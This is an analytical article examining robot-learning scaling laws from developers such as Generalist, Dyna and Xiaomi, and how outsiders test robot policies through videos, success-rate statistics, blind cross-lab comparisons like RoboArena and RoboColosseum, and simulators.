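Companies justify spending more on data and computing by arguing that their robots improve predictably with scale. The argument comes from language models, whose prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 327 papers, Sartor and Thompson found that robot models also improve with data, model size and computing, roughly along a power law. But their result combines different robots, tasks and scoring methods, so a company can't use it to predict how another 100,000 hours of data would affect its own robot. Since late 2025, several developers have tried to find out by training the same model on different amounts of data.

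### GEN-0's power law

Generalist described its results for GEN-0 with the formula

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of trajectories in the pretraining data. L is the model's error in predicting the next action, after Generalist has adapted it to a particular set of tasks. D_c and α are constants chosen to fit the results, and α sets how quickly the error falls as D grows. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would multiply the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, which would reduce it by 21%. The next tenfold increase would reduce the remaining error by 21%.

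Generalist pretrained models on different subsets of its data and then adapted each one to 16 sets of tasks at once, including building Lego and packing fast food. Models pretrained on more data had lower error on all 16 sets. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion benefited more from the data.

The power law describes prediction error, not how often a robot succeeds. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and success rates rose with pretraining data when each model had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. It made sure that different people had collected the pretraining and task-specific data in different places. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task-specific data, about 100 times the 5.6 hours, so they do not show what pretraining can do by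 itself.

Generalist says it can use the law to predict a model's error at handling clothes after training on a billion trajectories. But the formula sets no lower limit on the error, so with enough data the predicted error approaches zero. Two people will button the same shirt differently, so no model could predict every recorded movement exactly. At some point the error has to fall more slowly than the formula implies, and the formula can't be used to find that point.

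### EgoScale's logarithm

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video. For each model they took the lowest error it reached in predicting wrist and hand movements in 2,000 held-out recordings, and fitted

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

Under this law, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, whereas under a power law each doubling would lower it by the same percentage. The fit has an R² of 0.9983, so the curve accounts for nearly all the variation among the five results.

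Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but that can't be right. The predicted error would reach zero at about 3,000 hours and be negative at 10,000, and a squared error cannot be negative. They probably meant thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The error would still reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the law must break down before then. They write that they do not extrapolate beyond the range they measured, but in their introduction they say the law enables them to extrapolate.

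They also tested the models on a real robot with two dexterous hands. The average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 with 20,000. These scores include partial credit. For example, a robot that grasps a bottle and gives the cap three continuous turns earns 0.6 even if the cap stays on. They normally trained each policy twice and ran each version about ten times per task, so each average over the five tasks covers roughly 100 attempts, more than in many robotics papers.

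Zheng and colleagues can fairly say that the benefit per doubling did not shrink up to 20,000 hours. But their report of no evidence of diminishing returns is wrong about the benefit per extra hour, which always shrinks on a logarithmic curve. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error by as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but requires ten times as many extra hours.

### What Dyna announced and what it measured

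Dyna Robotics tested a much wider range, with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video. Each dataset contained the smaller ones and kept the same mix of sources. In its press release, Dyna claims that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with each added hour and has not reached a plateau.

Dyna's technical report gives several measurements for the same four models. The first is error on held-out human video, to which Dyna fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.0184. At that rate, a thousand times as much data lowers the error by only 12%.

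The second is error on recordings of 39 robot tasks, before the models had trained on any robot data. The fitted exponent is 0.0713, which implies a 15% reduction in error for every tenfold increase in data. The measured errors were 0.180, 0.174, 0.124 and 0.117, so the actual reductions were 3%, 29% and 6%. Dyna notes the bend between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Error fell with each increase in data, but three reductions this uneven are poor evidence of a smooth law.

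The third measurement used physical robots. Dyna adapted each model to 14 tasks with at most 10 hours of robot data per task. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports average scores of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%. The press release omits these averages, and several of its other figures differ from those in the technical report.

| Subject | Press release | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
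| Gain from more pretraining | 20% to 80–90% on "high-precision manufacturing tasks" | 20% to 80–90% on one task; 20% to 53% on average |
| Number of benchmark tasks | 15 | 14 |
| Robot data for untwisting a bottle cap | 13 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Meaning of "1.55×" in the comparison with DYNA-1 | Rate of passing customer quality standards | Task success rate, over 7 tasks |

The first row matters most. The 14-task average also starts at 20%, so a reader who sees "20% to 80–90%" could easily mistake that for the overall result. The number of tasks and the minutes of data matter little, although both figures remain in the corrected release.

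The last row is harder to explain, because Dyna says in the release that both models had a 99.9% task success rate, so one could not have succeeded 1.55 times as often as the other. The release may combine results from two different tests. In any case, DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 have different designs, and Dyna says it matched their training data, so the comparison is not evidence about whether more hours of data help.

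### Four points and a lockbox

A straight line fitted to the four averages rises by 11.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. Extending the line to the 10 million hours that Dyna hopes to collect gives about 65%.

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but it has two adjustable constants and was fitted to only four points. An S-shaped curve or one that levels off at 60% would fit about as well. Even if a straight line is the right shape, the scatter of the points gives a 95% prediction interval of about 46% to 85% at 10 million hours, which ranges from slightly worse than today's result to far better.

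One task also has a large effect on the result at a million hours. In Lockbox Key Turning, the robot scored 0% with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of pretraining, and 90% with a million. If all 14 tasks count equally, this task accounts for 6.4 of the 8 points the average gained between 100,000 and a million hours. Without it, the averages for the other 13 tasks would be about 22%, 30%, 48% and 50%, so the last tenfold increase in pretraining would have added about 2 points.

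A straight line through those 13-task averages still gives about 64% at 10 million hours. The forecast hardly changes even though the gain at the last step has almost disappeared, so a reader could not tell from the fit that progress was slowing.

Dyna could reasonably reply that leaving out the lockbox discards the most interesting result. Some skills may appear only with enough data. A sudden jump can also hide steady progress. If a task requires ten steps in a row, a robot with a 60% chance of completing each step will finish the task less than once in 100 attempts, while one with a 99% chance will finish it 90% of the time. The lockbox result is evidence that a million hours was useful, but nobody could have predicted the 90% from the three zeros before it.

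Each model also seems to have had only a few attempts at each task, which limits what the scores can show. The scores for untwisting a bottle cap were 10%, 10%, 40% and 50%, which is consistent with ten attempts per model. If so, the last increase is one extra success. The scores for fetching a drink were 58%, 75%, 83% and 83%, which is consistent with twelve attempts per model. That score did not rise with the last 900,000 hours.

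The evidence that more data improves performance is stronger than the evidence for the shape of the curve. The model trained on a million hours of data was the best of the four on nine of the 14 tasks. If the amount of data made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 500 times, ignoring ties. But this calculation treats the tasks as independent, and all 14 used the same pretrained model, so a lucky training run could have helped on many of them.

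Dyna's claim to the first scaling law based on human data is also doubtful, because Zheng and colleagues published a curve relating human video to robot performance six months earlier. Dyna's may be the first based on error on recordings of robots that the model had never seen, which is a narrower claim.

### Does a lower prediction error mean a better robot?

Most of the cleanest curves plot prediction error, because a computer can measure it on thousands of recordings without moving a robot. Developers argue that this error is a good indicator of success. Zheng and colleagues say their validation loss strongly predicts robot performance. *EgoStudy* (2026) reports that lower error coincided with higher success in a simulated kitchen benchmark, RoboCasa-GR1, at the three data sizes where it measured both.

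These comparisons don't show whether error is useful for choosing between models. If error falls and success rises as data increases, the two will correlate whether or not one depends on the other. A better test would compare models trained in different ways on the same amount of data, and check whether those with lower error also do better on the robot.

Dyna ran an experiment that bears on this. It kept the video with action labels at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours without them. Error on the unseen robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while error on held-out human video became about 4% worse. Anyone who judged these models by their error on human video, as Zheng and colleagues do, would have concluded that the extra video was useless. (The starting error of 0.340 is nearly double that of the 1,000-hour model in Dyna's main experiment, so the two experiments probably differed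 in other ways too.)

Lower prediction error does not necessarily make a robot succeed more often. Prediction error is averaged over every moment of a recording, but a robot may fail because it is off by a few millimetres at the moment of contact. The model is also always scored on situations that a person reached, while a robot that drifts slightly off course soon faces situations that are missing from the recordings.

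*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, then stayed about the same, at 82%, with 160 hours. The developers attribute the remaining failures to situations that the robot gets into but the demonstrators don't, and conclude that people need to step in and correct the robot rather than record more good examples. The results show that success can rise steeply with more data and then level off within a few dozen hours. They don't contradict Dyna's or Generalist's results, because the data was for one task rather than for broad pretraining.

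The best evidence for a link between prediction error and real-robot success comes from measuring both at several data sizes. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports both for a model trained on 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours of robot recordings. Prediction error fell and success rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the hours (R² of 0.949 and 0.970, respectively). These five data sizes support a link for that model, but the amount of data affects both quantities and may explain why they change together.

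### Hours, variety and training time

A larger share of a dataset usually contains more homes, people and objects as well as more hours. A curve plotted against hours may therefore show the effect of variety instead. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues, who found that a policy's ability to generalise followed an approximate power law in the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. In *EgoStudy*, more diverse datasets gave a lower error in predicting wrist movement for both kinds of model tested.

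Dyna's law might hold at 10 million hours if Dyna got there by filming ten times as many places, but the benefit could be much smaller if it filmed the same places for ten times as long. An experiment could separate the effect of more places from that of more hours by holding the hours fixed and changing the number of places.

Training time can be confounded with data in the same way. *SWAM* (2026) plots real-robot performance against "pretraining video hours" at about 22,500, 45,000, 67,500 and 90,000 hours, which correspond to 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps. The models with more hours had also trained for longer, so the chart cannot show whether new video or extra training caused the improvement.

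*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* avoids this by keeping the number of training steps, the robot data and the simulated data the same. Success still rose with every increase in human video, over four tasks with 20 attempts each. But when training steps are equal, a model repeats a small dataset more often and may memorise it. Zheng and colleagues and Xiaomi both saw this with their smaller datasets, where error on held-out recordings fell and then began to rise. Part of the advantage of a large dataset may be that the model takes longer to memorise it.

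The choice of test can determine whether a trend appears. *Open-HumanWAM* increased egocentric video from 100 to 50,000 hours and tested the resulting policies in simulation. The success rate stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% in the standard setting, but rose from 49.1% to 73.2% in unfamiliar scenes. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that the extra video had not helped. Companies usually choose their own tasks, so even without intending to mislead, they can choose ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for performance to improve.

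### How far other developers' results agree

Xiaomi, JD and ACE Robotics have all reported that more human data improves their robots. They used different data and robots, so a mistake in Dyna's experiment would not explain their results. But all three tested their own models, as Dyna did.

Xiaomi gives the most detail. Its paper's title and model card emphasise 100,000 hours of data, but Xiaomi says its computing budget limited the scaling experiment to about 20,000. Without any pretraining on actions, the robot succeeded in 26% of attempts at four household tasks in unfamiliar homes and other places. Success rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of gripper data and 75% with 20,000 hours. The first 2,500 hours added 27 points and the next 17,500 added 22, with only 6 of those coming from the last doubling of the data. Xiaomi acknowledges that the gains were slowing, but says there was no sign that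 they had stopped. Increasing the model's size from about 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters also raised success from 61% to 79%.

JD trained JoyAI-RA 0.5 on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its human video, or about 5,300 to 53,000 hours. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, scores on a real robot rose with each increase and had not levelled off. This supports Dyna's claim only over a tenfold range, but Dyna's four datasets span a thousandfold range.

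ACE Robotics reports the steepest rise. It pretrained versions of Kairos 3.2 on 50,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 200,000 hours of data and tested them on ten tasks with a Unitree G1 humanoid. Average success rose from 46.4% to 75.0%. The company has released the model, so outsiders can test it, but to check the curve they would also need the three versions trained on less data.

*Any2Act* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robot recordings. Average success rose from 24.2% with 400 hours to 42.6% with 2,000 hours and 65.1% with 10,000 hours. The table compares the rise in each experiment, calculated from its smallest and largest datasets.

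| Model | Reported by | Hours compared | Average score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-HumanWAM, unfamiliar scenes | *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 | 49.1% to 73.2% | 9 |
| DYNA-2 | Dyna Robotics | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 20% to 53% | 11 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Xiaomi | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% | 24 |
| Any2Act | *Any2Act* | 400 to 10,000 | 24.2% to 65.1% | 29 |
| EgoScale | Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | 30% to 71% | 32 |
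| Kairos 3.2 | ACE Robotics | 50,000 to 200,000 | 46.4% to 75.0% | 48 |

More data helped in every case, but the size of the benefit varies fivefold. This variation is unsurprising because the companies used different tasks, kinds of data and scoring rules, but it means outsiders have no common law for predicting the next robot's performance. The steeper trends also can't continue for long. At its present rate, Kairos 3.2 would reach 100% before 700,000 hours, so either the gains will slow or ACE Robotics will need harder tasks.

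Companies also have little reason to announce a flat curve, so the published results may give too favourable a picture. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) does report a curve that rose and then fell. Its developers pretrained policies on up to 5,000 hours of human video and tested them on three real-robot tasks, with 20 attempts at each. When they labelled the video with estimated hand movements, average success was 55% with no human video, 58% with 1,000 hours, 75% with 3,000 and 55% again with 5,000. The final drop, 12 fewer successes in 60 attempts, is larger than chance variation between attempts would usually produce, but one bad training run could explain it. When they used their own latent actions as labels instead, success rose at every step and reached 85%.

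## How do outsiders test trained robots?

Most of the success rates in the previous sections come from developers who built the model, chose the tasks and counted the successes themselves. Outsiders can examine the developers' videos and figures for gaps. If they have access to a model, they can also run it on their own robots.

### What a demonstration video leaves out

A video shows that a robot did something at least once, but not how often it failed before that. Rivière and Denain note in their February 2026 review for Epoch AI that most robotics demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips. One exception is an hour-long uncut video from the humanoid robot maker Figure, which shows a robot sorting packages on a conveyor belt. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. Because the video had no cuts, viewers could see the robot struggle and recover, and work out that it was about four times slower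 than an average worker.

Editing can hide a robot's speed. SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case changes speed as it plays, so Rivière and Denain could estimate only that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. Other companies speed up their videos of robots tidying bedrooms by up to ten times. Developers also choose what to time. Generalist says its GEN-1 model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, but it counts only the time from first touching the box to finishing the fold.

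A person may also be doing some of the work. 1X's video of its Neo humanoid watering plants does not appear to show the robot acting on its own. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts, but says people had to take over remotely in many unusual situations. Sometimes the help is visible but easy to overlook, as in a Berkeley demonstration of a robot assembling an IKEA shelf, where the robot positions the planks while a person drives every screw.

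It is hard to tell from a video whether a robot was trained on the objects shown. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on those locks. Using the key was one of a series of difficult tasks on which the company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time. A viewer could not have guessed that rate from one successful clip, or known whether the robot could open a different lock. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a skill does not transfer to new objects unless the developer shows that it does.

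Outsiders can also be too sceptical. Benjie Holson, who devised the series of tasks, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the key task to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence managed it without. The company's video was good evidence that the task was possible, though it gave little evidence of reliability.

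### How many attempts make 99%?

Generalist announced in April 2026 that GEN-1 has an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models achieve 64%. Generalist gave success rates for three tasks.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Longest run without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | over 200 |
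| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | over 100 |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% | |

The averages for these three tasks match those in the announcement, so the headline figure was probably calculated from them alone. Generalist also reports runs of 86 shirts and over 1,800 blocks, but gives no success rates for those tasks. It acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts behind each percentage. If 99% is rounded and includes at least one failure, Generalist must have made at least 67 attempts, because 65 successes out of 66 would round to 98%. But one failure in 67 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as 92%.

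The long runs are more informative, provided that every attempt in them succeeded. If a robot fails with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A run of 86 shirts is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.5%, 100 phones with up to 3%, and 200 boxes or vacuums with up to 1.5%. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 straight successes, and only the run of 1,800 blocks is longer than that.

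Generalist describes the runs as "without intervention", which means that nobody stepped in, but it does not say that every attempt succeeded. A robot can fold a shirt badly and move on to the next one. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA-1 folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with no interventions and a 99.4% success rate, so about five napkins must have gone wrong. Generalist shows several of its runs at 50 times real speed, so an hour of sorting car parts lasts 72 seconds, and a viewer would struggle to count the mistakes.

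A company can also publish only its best run. A robot that folds 98% of shirts successfully has an 18% chance of folding 86 in a row, but an 86% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate runs. Nothing suggests that Generalist chose its runs this way, but it doesn't say in its announcement how many runs it made. Attempts in a single session also share the same lighting, camera position and table, so 86 successes in one room are weaker evidence of general reliability than one success in each of 86 rooms.

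The improvement over GEN-0 is easier to believe than the exact 99% figure. On the vacuum task, a gap as large as the one between 50% and 99% would rarely happen by chance, even with only 20 attempts per model.

Many academic tests are even smaller. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers typically make fewer than 15 attempts per task. Nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 99.7%.

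Liao and colleagues suggest choosing the attempts more carefully. They varied the position of an object, the height of the table and the camera's viewpoint, and made 2,331 real attempts over three tasks. Their statistical model predicts the robot's score for every untested combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next attempt uses the combination expected to be most informative. With a limit of 100 attempts, this typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than choosing at random. Unlike a single success rate, the method also shows the conditions in which a robot fails.

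### Blind comparisons between laboratories

Outsiders can avoid many of these problems by choosing the tasks themselves and testing policies without knowing which is which. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, organised such a test at seven universities, all using the same type of Franka robot arm. Each comparison has five steps:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random.
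2. The evaluator receives only the network addresses of the computers running the policies, not their names.
3. The evaluator arranges some objects in front of the robot and writes an instruction.
4. The robot attempts the task with one policy and then the other, starting from as nearly the same arrangement as possible.
5. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy did better and explains why.

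Hiding the names is particularly important because several of RoboArena's organisers, including Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, also helped develop Physical Intelligence's models. Some of the seven policies in the test build on one of those models.

To turn the preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

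P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two equally able policies each win half the time, and a policy whose ability is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. A computer finds the abilities that best fit the recorded preferences.

This simple version ignores the task. If a task is so hard that both policies fail completely, the evaluator's preference reveals little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that tasks fall into several hidden groups, and use

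P(A beats B) = Σ ν_t · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)]

The sum runs over the groups t, where ν_t is the probability that a task belongs to group t, τ_t is the group's difficulty, and ψ allows a policy to be unusually good or bad at that kind of task. In the formula, A wins when it does well and B does not. If A has an 80% chance of doing well at a task and B has a 30% chance, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The computer estimates all these values from the preferences, so nobody has to label the tasks by difficulty.

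The evaluators made 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 attempts, and ranked all seven policies by average progress. The blind comparisons matched this reference ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. However, the blind comparisons had some advantage, because they used the same tasks and scenes as the reference ranking, while the conventional test used different ones.

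RoboArena also depends on the honesty of its participants. Teams earn credits for testing other people's policies and spend them on tests of their own. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered as evaluators often did not complete their assigned comparisons. If a team drops the comparisons that its own policy is losing, the ranking will be biased in its favour. Blinding makes this harder, but teams host their own policies and could notice when a test is using one. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study deliberate tampering.

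Developers now cite these rankings as evidence. NVIDIA, for example, cites RoboArena for the robot policy it built from Cosmos 3. A rank is better evidence than a company's own test, but it depends on which other policies were in the pool at the time. It also applies to only one type of robot arm and does not measure how often the policy completes a task.

### Low success outside the laboratory

A much larger test followed in autumn 2026. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) employed up to 30 full-time operators to test models in homes, offices, parks, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They used four robots: the cheap SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms and the Unitree G1 humanoid.

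In the part called the Open Track, evaluators made up tasks on the spot and compared two unnamed models at a time, as in RoboArena. They made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. Five of the eight models were VLAs already trained for the robot in use, but not for the particular task. The other three were the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

Nguyen and colleagues divided the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth, and no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of them. Across all models, robots completed 30.7% of the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% of those they rated hardest. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in all six categories, with an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average rival, but its success rates were only 6% to 13%. A company could therefore truthfully advertise its model as the top-ranked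 VLA in this test even though the model fails about nine times in ten.

MolmoAct2 may also have had an advantage. Its developers supplied the data used to prepare all the VLAs for two of the robots, and several people worked on both MolmoAct2 and RoboColosseum. Blind scoring prevents evaluators from favouring a model but can't correct for training data that suits one model better than the others.

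In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model made more progress 394 times and the VLA 265 times, with 242 ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of the VLAs by 11 to 12 percentage points of progress on average, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. Specialised training did not give these VLAs the clear lead on unfamiliar tasks that companies advertising their hours of robot data might expect.

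Robots succeeded much more often when they had been trained on the task itself. In the Fine-tune Track, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, on the same robot and in the same place as the test. They trained each VLA on those recordings and tested it 25 times on each task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 84.0% of attempts on the Franka arm and 93.6% on the YAM arms. Claims like Generalist's 99% are also about tasks the robot has already practised. A robot with such a high rate could still have a very low success rate on tasks that strangers invent.

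Even after training, none of the five VLAs completed any of the five tasks on the G1 humanoid, such as folding a towel or hanging up keys. Their average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. ACE Robotics reports 75% success on a G1, but with a different model and different tasks, so neither result disproves the other.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared how the VLAs ranked on the four robots. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every VLA has the same average rank. W was 0.24, no better than the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which no VLA completed a task. Leaving it out raises W to 0.51, compared with 0.33 expected by chance. With only five VLAs, even that is weak evidence that a VLA's rank on one robot predicts its rank on another.

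Open Track rankings also did not predict which models would do best after training on a task. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first in the Fine-tune Track. The two tracks used different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so the reversal has several possible causes. A buyer who plans to train a robot for one job needs a different test from a buyer who wants a robot that can handle any task.

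The Open Track rankings are reliable for the Franka and YAM arms but not for the SO-101. Nguyen and colleagues randomly divided the sites into two groups and ranked the models separately in each. About 85% of pairs of models came out in the same order in both groups on the Franka and YAM arms, compared with 59% on the SO-101, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

### Does the same test give the same result twice?

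RoboArena and RoboColosseum gain variety by letting conditions change, while *RoboDojo* keeps conditions as constant as possible. The robot, cameras and lights stay in fixed positions relative to one another. Before each attempt, the operator sees a transparent image of the required layout over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score a recording of the attempt without knowing which policy they are watching.

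To measure repeatability, the developers ran three policies through all 18 real tasks three times. Overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across the repeats. With ten attempts per task, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points for the best policy, so there was no sign that the equipment or operators added variation. Results for single tasks varied much more, because one extra success in ten attempts changes the rate by 10 points. A leaderboard like this can support a claim about a policy's average success rate, but rarely one about its skill at a particular task.

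The best policy on the real robots was again π0.5, with a success rate of 12.8%. People controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time, so the hardware could do the tasks. The table shows how much π0.5's success rate depends on the test.

| Test of π0.5 | Demonstrations per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum, two YAM arms | 100 | 93.6% |
| RoboColosseum, Franka arm | 100 | 84.0% |
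| RoboColosseum, SO-101 arm | 100 | 77.6% |
| RoboDojo, three two-armed robots | 100 | 12.8% |
| RoboColosseum, G1 humanoid | 100 | 0% |
| RoboColosseum, Open Track | none | at most 13% in any category |

The rates range from 0% to 93.6%, even though the evaluators used 100 demonstrations per task in every row but the last. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. RoboColosseum's include opening a drawer and putting a towel in a basket, while RoboDojo's include inserting tubes into holes and packing a backpack. Generalist says GEN-1 has mastered "simple tasks", but a success rate for these means little unless the company names them.

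RoboDojo also has rules against cheating. Developers can practise on the published layouts, so the organisers check each model on hidden ones too. For a verified place on the leaderboard, a developer must release the model and its code, and the organisers publish videos of the attempts. The organisers accept no commercial funding.

### Can a simulator replace the robot?

Physical tests are slow, so several groups test policies in physics simulators instead. A simulator is useful for this only if policies that do better in simulation also do better on real robots.

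*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, tested five policies on 120 simulated tasks. All five had learned from recordings of real robots, so none had been trained in the simulator. The best, again π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts. Four of the policies also had RoboArena scores, and their simulated success rates ranked them in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random order would match one time in 24. The correlation between the simulated success rates and the RoboArena scores was 0.68, but with only four policies the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to nearly perfect.

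A simulator is better suited to experiments that would take too long on a real robot. When Yang and colleagues replaced their usual instructions with vaguer ones, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. On two easy tasks, changing the lighting hardly affected π0.5, but moving the camera on the robot's wrist reduced its success rate to 60%. A company could keep the wrist camera in place throughout a demonstration, and viewers would not learn how much the robot's success depended on the camera's position. The simulation software also records mistakes that a success rate does not show, such as picking up the wrong object before the right one.

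RoboDojo provides a larger comparison, with both real and simulated scores for ten policies. The rank correlation between their average real and simulated scores is about 0.58. Most policies' ranks differed by only a few places, but InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. The real and simulated tasks are different, so the rankings may differ even if the simulator is accurate. Still, the result shows the risk of choosing a policy by its score in a general simulated benchmark.

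Two other projects report higher correlations. The *X2Real Technical Report*, from the robot developer X Square Robot, gives 0.84. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from RoboColosseum, gives 0.97 over 22 combinations of robot and task. These figures may measure something different from the RoboLab comparison. X Square Robot describes its figure as being for "a model", and Yin and colleagues compare scores across robots and tasks. A simulator can get a high correlation of this kind by correctly showing that stacking cups is harder than opening a drawer, and still put two similar policies in the wrong order. Buyers choosing between policies need to know how well the simulator ranks them on the same task.

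X Square Robot also measured how much scores depend on familiar conditions. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions like those in its training data and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. Other groups replace the physics simulator with a learned world model, which raises further problems.

### Which closed models have outsiders tested?

None of the tests described here included GEN-1, DYNA-2 or Figure's Helix. RoboArena's original seven policies were all publicly available, and RoboDojo's July 2026 leaderboards, RoboLab and RoboColosseum don't include any of these three models. DYNA-2 came out in August 2026, too late for most of the tests. Nguyen and colleagues mention GEN-1 and DYNA-2 only as examples of impressive company demonstrations.

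Secrecy about a model's weights does not fully explain this. RoboArena's evaluators connect to policies over the internet, so a company can keep its model on its own computers. RoboDojo offers private tests on the same terms, although its verified leaderboard requires models to be released. The three general-purpose models in RoboColosseum are also closed, but Nguyen and colleagues could test them because their developers sell access. To take part, a robotics company would have to offer similar access and adapt its model to a robot that the evaluators own. That could be a lot of work for Figure, which builds its own humanoid. It should be easier for Generalist, if GEN-1 needs as little robot data as the company says.

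Customers could also provide outside evidence. Generalist has given early partners access to GEN-1, and they could publish their own results. According to Rivière and Denain, Dyna's earlier model folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed for quality. That is far more attempts than in any laboratory test, and the robots were doing paid work. But towels are uniform and easy to fold, and about 2,000 were still rejected.

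Testing GEN-1's main claim on 300 boxes would take an outsider one hour of folding, at 12 seconds a fold, plus the time to set out each box. If an independent evaluator supplied the boxes, checked every fold and found no failures, that would be good evidence of at least 99% reliability on that task.

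## How is a simulated world tested against the real one?

A developer can estimate a robot policy's success rate without using a robot by running the policy inside a learned world model. The estimate is useful only if the generated events match what would have happened in reality. The video may look real even though its objects break the laws of physics, or the objects may move plausibly but not in response to the robot's commands. Even a model that responds well to commands may produce success rates that rank policies in the wrong order. Visual realism, physical plausibility, response to commands and policy ranking therefore need separate tests.

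### Looking real

*Cosmos 3* describes a test called Cosmos HUE, in which people judge the quality of generated videos. A model generates five videos for each of 100 prompts. AI software writes up to 20 yes-or-no questions per prompt, worded so that "yes" is always the good answer, and reviewers add questions about faults they have noticed. Two people answer each question for each video, and a third settles disagreements. In the test of animating a starting image, Cosmos3-Super scored 89.6, compared with 94.4 for real videos.

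Some of the questions concern physics, but yes-or-no answers measure it only coarsely. An annotator can confirm that a ball fell to the floor without noticing that it fell too slowly.

NVIDIA also entered a specialised version, Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video, in a public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where people vote on videos. In May 2026 it ranked first among models with downloadable weights and 22nd overall. Another group has since measured how fast objects fall in that model's videos.

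### Obeying physics

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, recorded about 1,560 real events with motion-capture cameras, including balls bouncing, cloth sagging and foam twisting. They compared five kinds of rigid-object event with videos from six models. For a falling ball, the test relies on the formula

s = ½at²

where s is the distance fallen from rest, a is the acceleration and t is the time. A graph of s against t² should be a straight line with a slope of a/2. Wang and colleagues gave each model a first frame and a description of the event. Software then located the ball in every generated frame and used the ball's known size to convert pixels to metres. They checked how straight the line was and calculated the acceleration from its slope. They tested sliding blocks in the same way, and timed the swings of a pendulum.

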